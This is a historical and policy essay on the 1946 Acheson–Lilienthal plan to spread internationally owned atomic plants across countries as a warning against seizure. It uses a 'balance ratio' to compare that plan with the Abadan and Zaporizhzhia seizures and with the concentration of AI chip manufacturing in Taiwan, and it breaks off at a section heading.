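# Spreading internationally owned plants across countries as a warning against seizure, from the 1946 atomic plan to Taiwan's chip factories

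## What siting was meant to achieve, and the terms needed to follow it

At the start of 1946 only the United States had atomic bombs, and its officials knew this would not last. The State Department asked a board of five consultants how the world might use atomic energy without a race to build weapons. David Lilienthal, who ran the Tennessee Valley Authority, chaired the board, and the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer was a member. *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946) proposed an international Atomic Development Authority that would own and run every dangerous operation, from uranium mines to the plants that produce bomb material, and would license countries and companies to run the safe ones. People soon called it the Acheson–Lilienthal Report, after Lilienthal and Dean Acheson, the under secretary of state whose committee oversaw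 the work.

The 1946 plan had to deal with the fact that a plant owned by an international body still stands on some state's soil, and that state can send in troops. Anyone who wanted to put other strategic plants under international ownership would face the same problem. An obvious candidate today is the small group of factories that make chips for artificial intelligence. Most of them are in Taiwan, an island that China claims and has never ruled out taking by force.

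Siting the atomic plants in different countries was meant to raise an alarm if one country seized them and to leave the others with a reserve. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* relied on siting because it conceded that a United Nations guard could be little more than a token against the host country's army. The Authority would spread its plants and stocks until it reached what the report called a strategic balance, in which no country would gain an advantage by seizing those on its soil. If a country seized them anyway, everyone would see it at once, and the others would have similar plants within their own borders. The seizer would need a year or more to make enough bombs to affect a war.

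### Seizure by the host and seizure by an invader

That argument is about seizure by the host, in which a government takes over a foreign or internationally owned plant on its own territory. Iran did this in 1951, when it nationalised the British-owned oil industry, including the refinery at Abadan. In seizure by an invader, a state instead takes a plant by conquering the territory it stands on, as Russia did with the Zaporizhzhia nuclear power station in Ukraine in March 2022. The danger to Taiwan's chip factories is also seizure by an invader, and hardly anyone worries that Taiwan's own government will seize them.

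The difference matters mainly because it affects when other countries find out. A host can seize a plant with almost no preparation visible from abroad. Its police are already there, its grid powers the plant and many of the staff are probably its own citizens, so the seizure itself may be the first sign of trouble. An invader of Taiwan would have to gather ships, troops and supplies and get them across more than a hundred kilometres of water, and other governments would see much of this before any soldier reached a factory. Owners and allies could use that time to fly engineers out, ship finished chips or prepare to disable the machines. The 1946 argument did not depend on such advance notice.

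The warning would work only if other governments believed what they saw. Commercial satellites showed Russia massing troops around Ukraine for months before February 2022, yet several European governments still doubted that it would attack.

An invasion also makes the alarm less useful. A host that seizes an atomic plant in peacetime reveals an intention that nobody could have proved the day before, but an army crossing the Taiwan Strait would reveal its intention and alarm the world whether or not the island made chips. For Taiwan, the benefit of spreading plants across countries would therefore come mostly from the reserve. The host's interests differ too. A host that seizes a plant wants it intact and running, but a host under invasion might rather see it wrecked than captured.

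Some cases fit neither description neatly. If a government in Taipei gave way to pressure without a fight, whoever replaced it would get the factories intact, with their staff still at work, which looks much more like seizure by the host. In a blockade, nobody takes the factories, but their chips cannot leave.

### Four questions, and two quantities

The 1946 argument works only if several separate things go right. Each becomes a question that one can put to any seizure, past or feared:

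1. Is the seizure visible? An international plant has foreign staff on site, and if the host throws them out, their governments will know within hours.
2. What does it yield, and how soon? A stock of nearly pure bomb material would help a seizer quickly, whereas a uranium mine would help only after a long chain of further work.
3. What do others still hold? A country that takes one of five equal plants leaves four in other hands.
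4. Will they act in time? Four plants abroad are of little use if the governments that host them spend the whole year arguing about sanctions.

"Warning time" here means the time from a seizure until the seized plant's output gives the seizer an important advantage. The consultants estimated it at a "year or more". It includes the time needed to get the plant running under new management, make the product and turn it into something useful. For a bomb, that last step is fairly short. An AI chip gives nobody an advantage until it is installed in a data centre with thousands of others, so the warning time continues past the fab's first good wafer. Because warning time starts at the seizure, the run-up to an invasion is additional.

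Whether the warning time is long enough depends on what other countries must do in that time. Under the 1946 plan, they would take over the Authority's plants on their own soil and convert them while the seizing country converted its own. If they all started on the same day, they would finish at about the same time, so the seizing country's lead would be no longer than the others' delay in starting. Countries without a comparable plant would have to build one first, and they would make little progress in a year.

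The balance ratio, which quantifies the third question, is the comparable capacity left in other hands divided by the capacity that the seizer took. When it is above 1, the others together hold more than the seizer took. If a share *s* of the world's capacity is on the territory in question, the seizer had none before and nothing gets broken, the ratio is (1 − *s*)/*s*. One plant in five gives 0.8/0.2, or 4, and one plant in two gives 1. *Semiconductors including chip design for AI*, a U.S. Commerce Department market guide for exporters, puts Taiwan's share of leading-edge chip manufacturing at more than 90%, which gives a ratio of at most 0.11.

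It is easy to read too much into the ratio. "Together" assumes that the other countries pool what they have. If five countries have one equal plant each and an invader seizes one, the ratio is 4, but any other country acting alone can at most match the invader. "Comparable" excludes a factory that makes chips for washing machines, however large it is. The ratio also leaves out any plants the invader has at home, and if there are some, it overstates the others' position. Finally, the ratio measures only relative position. If the fighting wrecks every factory in Taiwan, the capacity in the invader's hands falls to nothing and the ratio shoots up, but everyone else loses the same supply of chips as if the factories had been captured intact.

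### From a design to a finished AI chip

"Capacity" here could refer to any of several industries. An AI accelerator, a processor used to train and run large AI models, passes through all of them before it reaches a data centre, and a different country or firm leads in each.

The first step in making a chip is design, in which engineers use software to arrange tens of billions of transistors, the tiny switches that do the computing, and the wiring between them. American firms lead in design, and Nvidia is well ahead in AI chips. Nvidia owns no chip factory, so it sends its designs to a foundry, a company that makes chips to other firms' designs. The U.S. Commerce Department names Nvidia, Apple and AMD as firms that rely heavily on one foundry, the Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company, or TSMC.

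The foundry makes chips from the design in a fabrication plant, or fab. The raw material is a wafer, a polished silicon disc 30 centimetres across. Machines lay a thin film on the wafer, coat the film with a light-sensitive layer, project a pattern onto the coating and etch away whatever the pattern leaves exposed. They repeat this for dozens of layers, and a wafer can spend months in the fab. A leading-edge fab, meaning one that uses the most advanced production processes in volume, prints its finest layers with extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography, because ordinary light has too long a wavelength for details that small. EUV machines produce this light by firing a laser at droplets of molten tin, and mirrors carry it from a patterned plate, the mask, to the wafer.

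Only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, sells these machines. TSMC is by far the largest user of the technology they make possible. It took 69.9% of the world's foundry revenue in 2025, and Samsung, in second place, took 7.2%, according to TrendForce figures reported in Focus Taiwan's *TSMC rides AI wave to net nearly 70% of global foundry market* (2026). Those figures combine old and new processes, and Taiwan's share at the leading edge is higher still.

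A fast processor is of little use if it has to wait for data, so an AI chip carries its own high-bandwidth memory, a stack of memory dies (a die is a single piece of chip cut from a wafer) with vertical connections running through it. Two South Korean firms, SK Hynix and Samsung, make most of the world's supply, and the American firm Micron makes most of the rest.

The last stage is advanced packaging, which joins the processor and the memory stacks into one working chip. Conventional packaging, which puts a die in a protective case with contacts on the outside, can't carry enough data between processor and memory. In CoWoS, TSMC's main process, the dies sit side by side on a slab with much finer wiring than a circuit board could carry. TSMC leads in this stage as well, and most of its packaging lines are in Taiwan.

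A finished accelerator needs all of these, so the scarcest stage limits how many anyone can make. A country with plenty of fabs but no packaging lines cannot finish its processors. One therefore has to work out the balance ratio for each stage, because a comfortable figure for wafers doesn't show whether there is enough packaging. The need for every stage would also limit an invader of Taiwan, which would reach the fabs and packaging lines but not the lithography firm, the Korean memory plants or most of the designers.

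Marciniak (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation*, argues that control over bottlenecks like these can give states and companies power that does not come directly from military superiority. That describes the position of the Netherlands or Taiwan quite well. The worry about an invasion is the reverse, that a state would use military superiority to seize a bottleneck.

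### Who owns TSMC

Unlike the Atomic Development Authority, TSMC is a listed company under Taiwanese law, with headquarters in Hsinchu, and it exists to make money for its shareholders. Many of them are foreign, which can make the company look more international than it is.

TSMC's annual report for 2025 (TSMC, 2026) lists its ten largest shareholders as of 17 December 2025. The largest entry, at 20.49%, is the pool of American depositary receipts, certificates that a bank issues against TSMC shares so that investors can trade them in New York. Taiwan's National Development Fund, an arm of the government, is second with 6.38%. The government of Singapore holds 2.08% and Norway's central bank 1.81%. The list gives no total for foreign owners, but the entries that look foreign (the receipts, Singapore, Norway and four American funds) add up to 28.7%, excluding foreign investors too small for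 the top ten. The best figure for total foreign ownership comes from the press. The Straits Times' *Nvidia fallout hastens global investor exodus from TSMC shares* (2026) puts it at about 68%, the lowest since 2005.

The board also looks mostly foreign. Of the ten directors TSMC names, five are US nationals, one is British and four are Taiwanese. One of the Taiwanese directors represents the National Development Fund.

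Although foreigners own roughly two thirds of TSMC and fill most of its board seats, the company is not international in the sense of the 1946 plan. Under that plan, no nation would have legally owned the plants, and the Authority would have worked under a charter negotiated by governments, which would probably have included a siting plan. TSMC's foreign owners are mostly funds and savers who bought shares. No treaty binds them to one another or obliges any government to act if somebody seizes the factories.

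Legal ownership of the plants would hardly matter in an invasion. TSMC owns all of its Arizona subsidiary, 72.65% of its Japanese manufacturing venture and 70% of the German one. A conqueror who installed new directors at the Hsinchu headquarters could claim legal control of those businesses too. The American, Japanese and German governments would almost certainly reject the claim, and the plants in their countries would stay under their control. The invader would take the fabs in Taiwan regardless of who owned the shares. The comparison with 1946 therefore concerns where the plants stand and how many comparable ones stand elsewhere, rather than who owns them.

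## The 1946 plan to spread atomic plants among nations

When Lilienthal's consultants wrote *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, every large atomic plant in the world was in the United States. Reactors at Hanford, in Washington State, turned uranium into plutonium. Works at Oak Ridge, in Tennessee, separated uranium-235, the rare form that can fuel a bomb, from the far more common uranium-238. The laboratory that designed the bombs was at Los Alamos, in New Mexico. The report pointed out that this left other countries with two poor protections against atomic attack, which were to trust American intentions or to try to build secret plants of their own. Countries that feared the United States would feel safer only when the Authority ran similar plants inside their borders.

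The plan therefore meant building dangerous plants in countries that had none. The consultants supported this because they thought national rivalry made the plants much more dangerous than they would be in international hands, and the rivalry could hardly end while one country had them all.

### How the Authority would place its plants

The consultants expected the Authority's charter to need a systematic plan for where to put everything it owned, including stockpiles, refineries, separation plants and reactors, in case the United Nations or the Authority itself collapsed, wholly or in part. International staff, licences and inspections would stop working if the institution collapsed, but the plants would remain where they had been built, so their locations would still offer protection when the rest of the scheme had failed. Governments would have to agree on the plan at the start, while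 they were still cooperating.

Countries would get plants on strategic grounds. The consultants had to spell this out because countries would also want the plants for their electricity. Reactors that make plutonium give off a lot of heat, and although Hanford's ran too cool to drive generators, the consultants expected the Authority to design hotter ones. A country short of coal and hydropower would want one badly. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* acknowledged the conflict between putting plants where people most needed power and keeping countries from fearing their neighbours' plants, and it put security first. Once a country had qualified on strategic grounds, its government could choose the site that best suited its economy, and the Authority would hand over electricity at the plant's edge or deliver steam.

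Countries might instead bid for the reactors that the consultants considered safe, and those with expensive coal or oil would presumably bid the most. These reactors would run on "denatured" fuel, which the Authority would treat so that nobody could readily make a bomb from it.

Letting the host choose the site probably made the plan easier for governments to accept, but it also let a government put the plant next to an army base. Once the host's factories depended on the plant's electricity, it would have a second motive for a takeover. A government facing blackouts might send in troops to keep the power on, and to other countries this would look much like a move towards a bomb.

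The consultants did not say how many plants there should be or which countries should have them. They left the distribution of stocks and plants as an open question and expressed confidence that negotiators could answer it. But their argument implied that some plants should go to countries the United States distrusted, since there could be no balance if the most likely rival had none. The same idea appeared decades later in proposals for an international uranium plant in Iran.

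### What a seizure would set off

Suppose a host seizes its plant anyway. The UN guards, "little more than a token", would not stop it.

If a host country seized an international plant, there would be no doubt about what it was doing. Under the plan only the Authority could lawfully mine uranium, build a plutonium reactor or separate isotopes, so a government that did any of these would be in violation, and nobody would need to prove its purpose. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* compared an unauthorised mine to a red light and described interference with an international plant as the clearest sign of danger. It called a seizure an "instantaneous dramatic danger signal". The drama mattered to the consultants because they were thinking of public opinion. An inspector's report that some kilograms of material were missing would start an argument about bookkeeping, but voters in other countries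 could understand a newspaper photograph of soldiers marching the Authority's engineers out of a plant.

Other countries would then respond with the plants on their own soil. The consultants were vague about this in the chapter on siting, where they wrote of "all possible measures of defense", but they were blunter in the chapter on the transition. There, *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* says that a seizure would leave other nations able to act "either alone or in concert", and it describes the United States taking over the facilities available to it to prepare for atomic war. One seizure would therefore lead to more seizures. The plan did not guarantee that anyone would get the first plant back, but a country that restarted the arms race would have no head start, and so would have little reason to restart it.

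The plan also included measures to slow any country's conversion of plants and stocks into bombs. The Authority would design its plants to be as little dangerous as possible, keep its stocks as small as sensible engineering allowed, and dilute or denature material wherever it could. These measures would slow the countries responding to a seizure as well as the country that carried it out, so they would not change who was ahead. They mattered because governments hesitate, and a month of argument in foreign capitals may lose the war if a stolen stock can become bombs in two weeks. The consultants estimated that conversion would take a year or more, which leaves time for that argument.

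### Five plants in five countries

The consultants gave no worked example, but suppose the Authority has five equal plants in five countries, none of which has any other source of bomb material. If one country seizes its plant, the balance ratio is 4. If two countries act together, they hold two plants against three, and the ratio falls to 1.5.

| Hosts that seize their plants | Plants left with others | Balance ratio if all the others act together | Ratio if only one other host acts |
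|---|---|---|---|
| One | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| Two in collusion | 3 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Three in collusion | 2 | 0.67 | 0.33 |

The last column is the worrying one. A host acting alone can match a single seizer, but it has only half of what two colluding hosts have. All three remaining hosts must act to reach the ratio of 1.5, and if one stays neutral, the other two can only match the colluding pair.

Adding more hosts would help less than one might expect. With *n* equal plants in *n* countries and *k* colluding hosts, the ratio of remaining to seized plants is (*n* − *k*)/*k*, so ten plants would give a ratio of 9 after one seizure. But each of the nine remaining hosts would still have just one plant. More hosts would enlarge the potential coalition against the seizer, but more governments would have to agree.

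In fairness to the consultants, they claimed only that a seizure "need not place [the other nations] at a disadvantage". One determined host with a similar plant is enough for that, so their claim does not require a ratio of 4.

Even so, the arithmetic depends on conditions that the Authority could not have taken for granted. One is that the plants are interchangeable. A country with a reactor and the chemical works to extract plutonium can make bomb material, but a country with only a uranium refinery cannot, so its refinery should not count as one plant out of five. To give every host similar plants, the Authority would have had to build much the same works in each country and train people there to run them. That would be expensive, and it would create five countries that knew how to make bomb material where there had been one, or three counting the wartime help of Britain and Canada.

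Another condition is that nobody has a hidden stock or plant. The consultants argued that a secret programme from mine to bomb would be too vast to conceal. The UN Atomic Energy Commission, a body of twelve governments that the General Assembly set up in January 1946 to work on international control, examined this more closely in its *Report to the Security Council* (1946). It found that mines, reactors and separation plants have distinctive features that would help inspectors find them. Secret refineries and metal works would be harder to find, and detecting secret bomb manufacture as such was "almost impossible". The Commission concluded that the thing to prevent was unauthorised accumulation of the fuel.

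A government could shorten the warning time by designing its bombs, machining the non-nuclear parts and training the crews in secret, then seizing the plant only when everything except the fuel was ready. The other hosts, having made no such preparations, would start from nothing on the day of the seizure. Even with equal plants, and even if they began work within hours, they would finish their bombs later.

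The ratio of 4 also holds only if the other host countries act together and trust one another. Each would be sending soldiers into an international plant on its own soil, the same act that had alarmed them when the first country did it. If France took over its plant in response to a Soviet seizure, Britain would have to believe that France meant to help. Some hosts might prefer to wait and let others take the risk. Countries with no plant would have to rely on a friendly country that had one.

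Finally, the hosts have to respond within the warning time. They might manage it in a year, even after a good deal of quarrelling, but probably not in three months. Within two weeks of publication, the scientists who knew most about bomb material had given reasons to doubt that there would be a year's warning.

### Denaturing and the one-year estimate

The State Department published the consultants' work on 28 March 1946, and the press was particularly interested in denaturing. Some readers seem to have thought that scientists had found a way to make atomic fuel harmless. General Leslie Groves, who had run the wartime bomb programme, called together twelve of its scientists and engineers to clear this up, and the State Department released their statement on 9 April as a follow-up to *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*. Two of the signers, Oppenheimer and Charles Thomas, had sat on Lilienthal's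 board.

The twelve explained denaturing as mixing the explosive material with another isotope of the same element, which differs in weight but behaves identically in chemical reactions, so ordinary chemistry cannot separate the two. Separating them requires a plant like those at Oak Ridge, although a smaller one would do. Building such a plant and processing enough material for a significant number of bombs would probably take one to three years.

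So far this agrees with the consultants. But the twelve also considered a country that already had a separation plant ready to run, and estimated that it would need only "some months" before bomb production became significant. They wrote that it would be unwise to count on denaturing for as much as a year's delay unless one could be reasonably sure that no such plant existed.

The 1946 plan, however, would itself have put separation plants in several countries and leased denatured fuel for licensed reactors to governments all over the world. A host could seize the Authority's separation plant on its soil and feed it fuel from reactors it was already running legally, without needing the Authority's stockpile. For that host, an estimate of some months looks more accurate than a year. The longer estimate fits a host that seized only denatured stocks and had to build the separation works itself.

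Keeping separation plants out of countries that had many licensed reactors might fix this, but those countries would then lack one of the similar plants that were supposed to protect them. The consultants wanted both balance and delay, and here those goals conflict.

The twelve also cautioned in their statement that, for some materials, denaturing would make a weapon much less effective but would not rule one out completely. In 1962 the United States exploded a device made from reactor-grade plutonium, which contains much more of the unwanted isotopes than bomb-makers prefer. This plutonium is harder to work with, but a country that seizes it can make a bomb without purifying it first.

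The siting argument still holds, since the other hosts could presumably also start producing within months, so no country's relative position changes. But governments would have less time to notice a seizure, argue about it and decide what to do, and the plan had no other provision for slow governments. The twelve still expected denaturing to help within the consultants' scheme, and they denied that the scheme had ever relied on it alone.

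### Getting from one country to several

The analysis so far assumes that the Authority's plants were already spread among nations. When governments signed the charter, all the plants would still have been in the United States. If the US government had taken them back then, the balance ratio would have been zero.

The ratio of plant capacity elsewhere to what the United States could seize would have stayed low for years. Suppose the United States has two equal plants and the Authority adds plants of the same size abroad, one country at a time. The first brings the ratio to 0.5, the second to 1, and the third to 1.5. Meanwhile, the first foreign host to break the agreement would have one plant against two American ones. During those years, the siting plan would restrain every country except the United States, the only one that already had bombs.

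The consultants openly told their American readers that such facilities would remain in the United States throughout the transition, so that if the plan broke down partway, the country would be in a "favorable position" with regard to atomic weapons. They were writing for the State Department, and Washington would not have accepted a proposal that left the United States exposed. Soviet readers would probably have seen the same passage as a reason to distrust the plan.

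The order of events made the plan worse from the Soviet side, because the Soviet Union would have to open its territory before knowing whether the United States would give up its plants and bombs. The Authority's first job would be to take control of the world's uranium and thorium, which meant sending geologists into every country that might have some. The United States would hand over Oak Ridge and Hanford, its stocks of bomb material, its bombs and the Los Alamos laboratory only afterwards, on a timetable set by the charter. The consultants suggested that the charter might forbid some steps until a set number of years had passed, or until the Authority certified that it had raw materials under satisfactory control.

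There was a case for the American side too. The consultants separated what the United States knew from what it had built. It could hold on to the plants until late in the process, but it would have to share knowledge early, because the negotiators could not discuss controls on something they didn't understand, and nobody can take knowledge back. They guessed that the theoretical part might save a rival a year or so, or perhaps nothing. They also thought that the monopoly was a wasting asset. Most people who had considered the matter expected things to change profoundly within five to twenty years whatever the United States did. (The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, about three and a half years after the consultants wrote.)

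It would be hard to design a timetable that removed this problem, because construction takes years and some country has to be ahead in the meantime. An authority for leading-edge chip factories would face the same problem, with Taiwan in the place of the United States.

### Baruch's demand for sure punishment

President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier who had advised several presidents, to present the American proposals to the UN Atomic Energy Commission, which he did on 14 June 1946. Baruch kept the Authority and most of the functions the consultants had proposed for it, but he was dissatisfied with a plan that gave warning of a violation without setting the response in advance. He asked for "immediate, swift, and sure punishment" of violators and listed the seizure of any Authority plant among the punishable acts.

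The United Nations Charter allows each of the five permanent members of the Security Council (the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China) to veto the Council's decisions, so a permanent member that seized a plant could block its own punishment. Baruch insisted that nobody should be able to use the veto this way. His reason, that the bomb "does not wait upon debate", fits the siting argument well.

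The consultants wanted other countries to have the means to respond and assumed that fear would motivate them. Baruch wanted those countries to promise that they would respond together. In the five-plant example, the consultants had guaranteed only the ratio of 1, and he was trying to secure the ratio of 4. But a voting rule can only remove a legal obstacle. It cannot make the other four governments send troops or convert their plants, or give them more time to do so.

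The Soviet representative, Andrei Gromyko, objected at once. Records the UN Atomic Energy Commission printed with its report show him arguing with Baruch's colleague Ferdinand Eberstadt on 1 July 1946. Gromyko wanted governments to begin with a convention outlawing the bomb. Alexander Cadogan, for Britain, replied that they could outlaw it only by quickly planning an adequate system of control. Gromyko then said that parts of the American plan could not be reconciled with the Charter. Eberstadt said the Americans did not want to change how the Security Council worked, only to stop violators from escaping "just punishment". Gromyko asked whether they wanted the Authority to operate independently of the Council, and Eberstadt said his government had an open mind on this.

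In December 1946, the committee drafting the Commission's first report still could not agree on a passage denying wilful violators any legal protection "by veto or otherwise", and its chairman had to send the draft forward with the disagreement marked. The Soviet Union abstained when the Commission voted on 31 December. Its objection, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*, was that the proposal did not prohibit the bomb.

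### Location, stocks and quotas at the United Nations

The first report has surprisingly little on seizure, given how central the consultants had made it. The Commission had discussed the subject only in preliminary terms and judged its main questions "political rather than technical". It did accept that technical measures could reduce what anyone would gain from a seizure. The agency should schedule its operations to keep stocks of concentrated fuel small, if this didn't interfere too much with peaceful work, and it should itself store and transport all enriched or pure fuel. The Commission was more cautious than the consultants about ownership. It did not think the agency necessarily had to own the mines, and it had not yet discussed who should own the storage sites.

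Calling the questions political was fair, but it postponed them. Someone still had to decide which countries would get plants, how large each country's stocks could be, and who could change these figures later. The Commission took this up in its second report, adopted in September 1947. The subject entries in the UN Atomic Energy Commission's *Index to the Three Reports of the Commission* (1949) indicate how the discussion had shifted. The second report's programme of topics included principles for the geographical location of dangerous activities and stockpiles, and the index has long runs of page references to quotas for mining and for producing and distributing nuclear fuel.

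A quota here means a share that governments agree on in advance. It is attractive because it takes the most sensitive decision away from the agency's managers. If the treaty sets how much of the world's fuel and plant capacity each country may have on its soil, a later majority on the agency's board cannot quietly change the balance. The delegates had therefore returned to the consultants' suggestion of a siting plan in the charter, but now they had to specify each country's share.

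In August 1947 the United States, Britain, Australia, Canada, France, China and Brazil backed detailed proposals. The agency was to own all atomic ores and fuels and "possibly" the dangerous plants, according to the news report *Seven States Agree on Plan*. When the Commission voted on the second report a few weeks later, the Soviet Union opposed it and Poland abstained, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *United Nations Atomic Energy News* (1947).

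Gromyko had by then explained his objection to the agency itself, which went beyond the veto on punishment. In February he told the UN Security Council (1947) that the Commission's work had at least made each country's attitude clearer. In March he said that the agency would have a majority whose goodwill the Soviet people could not count on, and that they would not let it decide the fate of their economy. An agency that chose the sites for atomic plants would also choose which countries got a new source of energy, if atomic power turned out as people hoped.

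The balance ratio gives this objection more force than Gromyko's Western critics tended to allow. If each of the five permanent members had one plant, a Soviet seizure would leave four in other hands, a ratio of 4. That looked safe to Washington, but Moscow saw the other four members as the United States and three governments that usually voted with it, so the arrangement looked like encirclement. If those four took over their plants together, the Soviet Union would have one plant against four, a ratio of 0.25.

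No choice of sites solves this problem once the world has divided into two camps. If one camp has *a* plants and the other has *b*, the ratio is *b*/*a* when the first camp seizes its plants and *a*/*b* when the second does. The product of the two ratios is always 1, so any surplus for one camp is a shortage for the other. Equality is the best that both can have at once. Equality would have satisfied the consultants' modest claim that a seizure need not leave others at a disadvantage, but it would also have required the United States to accept half of the world's bomb-material capacity on Soviet or Soviet-allied territory. It is hard to imagine Congress ratifying that.

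Quotas were the obvious way to negotiate such a division. The Soviet side was willing to discuss them, but in a special convention separate from the main agreement. In the later General Assembly debate, one delegate argued that quotas for ore and fuel would make international ownership unnecessary. Resistance to international ownership also came from outside the Soviet bloc. India's delegate, Vijaya Lakshmi Pandit, supported the majority's plan in substance but would not accept international ownership of atomic raw materials while countries kept ownership of other materials, such as oil.

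The Soviet Union's proposal of 11 June 1947 left the plants in national hands. An international commission would inspect mines and plants periodically, carry out special investigations and make recommendations to governments and the Security Council. A scientific adviser who had followed the talks, writing in the IAEA Bulletin (1986), saw a great similarity to the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, under which most of the world's atomic plants now operate. Under such a system, spreading plants across countries provides no dramatic danger signal, because a government that already owns its plants has no need to seize them. Other countries have to depend on inspectors noticing that material is missing, which the consultants had considered the weak point of any inspection plan. Canada, China, France and Britain gave much the same answer in a 1948 joint statement that rejected the Soviet proposal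 as an inadequate basis for control.

### Blackett and his critics

The American plan's best-known Western critic was the British physicist P. M. S. Blackett, who won the Nobel Prize in 1948. His book *Fear, War, and the Bomb* appeared in the United States the following year. Blackett thought the plan served either to make the Soviet Union look at fault in the eyes of the world or to win a military advantage. Several of his arguments apply to the question of where to put the plants.

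He maintained that punishing a great power could only lead to war and the end of the United Nations, regardless of the voting rules. The reviewer in The Spectator (1948) saw considerable merit in this argument. It is a strong objection to Baruch, who presented punishment as something like law enforcement. I think it is a weaker objection to the consultants, who had assumed from the start that the United Nations might collapse and wanted countries to have plants of their own in case it did.

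Blackett's other objection, that the plan did not guarantee when each stage would begin, is harder to answer. He argued that the United States might therefore put off disposing of its bombs indefinitely. The consultants had largely conceded that the timing was open when they left the sequence of stages to negotiation and assured Washington that the United States would stay ahead. A fixed schedule in the charter would have helped, but the only penalty for missing it would have been the collapse of the plan, and the United States would still have had its plants.

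He also held that the Soviet Union needed atomic energy for its industry and that the plan could get in the way. The siting rule makes this plausible. If strategy comes first, a country that needs three more reactors for power can have them only if the Authority builds matching ones elsewhere, even where there is no demand for them. The consultants would presumably have replied that countries could have the safe reactors on ordinary economic terms. But they admitted that it would be several years before there was enough fuel to license any for power, and the statement of 9 April gave people more reason to question how safe the fuel was.

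Some replies to Blackett dealt with the man more than his argument. In *The Bomb and Blackett*, the American physicist Louis Ridenour allowed that Blackett could reason objectively on matters that did not touch his "faiths and implicit beliefs", and plainly thought that this subject did touch them. Ridenour may well have been right, but that doesn't settle whether a sanction against a great power is any different from a war.

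The dispute that matters most for the warning time was over how many bombs a seizer would need. *Letters on Blackett's book* (Torrey 1949) noted that Blackett expected a decisive result against the Soviet Union to take thousands of bombs, while William Laurence, who had covered the bomb for the *New York Times*, thought fifty would do. The consultants' year ran until a seizer had enough bombs for "an important influence" on a war, but they did not say how many that was. Suppose that a seized plant, once running, makes enough material for five bombs a month. It would reach Laurence's fifty in ten months, so if he was right, the consultants' year was about the right length, provided that the seizer started with no stock and no separation plant. Reaching two thousand would take more than thirty-three years, by which time anybody could have built plants to match it, so a single seized plant was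 not much of a danger if Blackett was right.

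## Two plants that were seized: Abadan in 1951 and Zaporizhzhia in 2022

The Atomic Development Authority was never created, so the closest evidence about seizure comes from plants with other owners. In 1951 Iran took over a British company's refinery on Iranian soil, and in 2022 Russia captured a Ukrainian nuclear power station during its invasion. Other countries learned of both seizures immediately. Neither Iran nor Russia got much out of the plant it took, but the reasons had little to do with what the consultants of 1946 had in mind.

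### Iran takes over its oil industry

The Anglo-Iranian Oil Company, later renamed British Petroleum, pumped oil in south-western Iran and refined most of it at Abadan, near the head of the Persian Gulf. In June 1951 Time magazine put the refinery's capacity at 500,000 barrels a day, the largest in the world. The company supplied a quarter of Britain's oil, including fuel for the Royal Navy.

Iranians had reason to feel cheated. Painter and Brew (2023) report in *The Oil Issue in Iran* that the company paid £118 million in British taxes between 1933 and 1948 and only £69 million to Iran. Mohammad Mossadegh, who led the nationalists in parliament, agreed to become prime minister in 1951 only if the oil industry was nationalised, and the shah signed the law on 1 May.

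Britain did not need a danger signal to know that Iran would seize the Abadan refinery, but it lost the refinery anyway. A government that thinks it is within its rights has little reason to hide what it is doing. Iranian politicians had argued publicly over the oil company's terms since 1949, and early in 1950 the shah's court minister warned the US State Department that nationalisation might follow unless the company quickly improved them.

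Iran earned almost nothing from Abadan after seizing it. Iranian oil output fell from 242 million barrels in 1950 to 10.6 million in 1952, according to Iran's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2025), and the only foreign sale in the first year was 300 barrels to an Italian merchant ship. Brew writes in *The Collapse Narrative* (2019) that Iran's exports had reached zero by September 1951 and that oil markets had recovered by early 1952.

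Some of the replacement oil came from fields in Kuwait that Anglo-Iranian shared with the American firm Gulf Oil. *Oilfields in Kuwait*, a news report from September 1951, gives the figures for July, when Abadan was closed. Kuwait produced 2.72 million tons that month, up from a monthly average of 1.82 million in the first half of the year. Iran produced 0.47 million, down from a monthly average of 2.63 million from January to May. Kuwait's increase therefore made up about two-fifths of Iran's shortfall within weeks.

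Companies also pumped more in Saudi Arabia and Iraq. The Iranian ministry puts the growth of Middle Eastern output at around 10% a year from 1951 to 1953, even with Iran almost out of the market. Iran had been producing about 37% of the region's crude, according to figures in the CIA's *The Importance of Iranian and Middle East Oil to Western Europe* (1951). By a rough calculation from these figures, the output of the region's other producers rose from 410 million barrels in 1950 to 780 million in 1952, an increase well above the 231 million barrels that Iran lost.

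### How much spare capacity it takes

The CIA had studied such a loss in January 1951, almost four months before nationalisation. It thought crude oil would be fairly easy to replace, because companies could reopen wells and drill known fields faster, but that refining would be harder. Plants elsewhere could process as much crude as Abadan did, but it would take at least six months to bring marginal refineries into use, change the mix of fuels produced and reroute tankers. That was a good estimate, given when the market recovered.

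The CIA also considered the loss of all Middle Eastern oil, 93 million tons a year. Spare capacity elsewhere could have replaced only about 40 million tons of it. The shortfall would have been about 10% of oil consumption outside the Soviet bloc, and even the United States, which produced nearly all the oil it used, would have had to ration.

The balance ratio helps explain the difference only if we also know how much more the others can produce. If their output is *R* times the output lost, they must raise it by a fraction 1/*R* to replace the loss. The table applies this to the CIA's figures for the non-Soviet world.

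| What is lost | Loss (million tons a year) | Left elsewhere (million tons a year) | Balance ratio | Increase needed | What the CIA thought possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iranian crude | 35 | 468 | 13.4 | 7.5% | Enough |
| Abadan's refining capacity | 27.5 | 471 | 17.1 | 5.8% | Enough, after at least six months |
| All Middle Eastern crude | 94.5 | 409 | 4.3 | 23% | About 10% |

A ratio of 4.3 is slightly better than the ratio in the example of five atomic plants in five countries, but for Abadan it would have meant rationing, because refineries outside Iran already had customers to serve. In the atomic case, the other hosts would not be trying to replace lost supply, and they could convert their plants from peaceful use even if the plants had been running at full power. Chip factories outside Taiwan, like the refineries, already have customers. At the ratio of 0.11 for Taiwan's leading-edge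 chips, those factories would have to add about nine times their present output to replace the loss.

### Why Iran couldn't sell its oil

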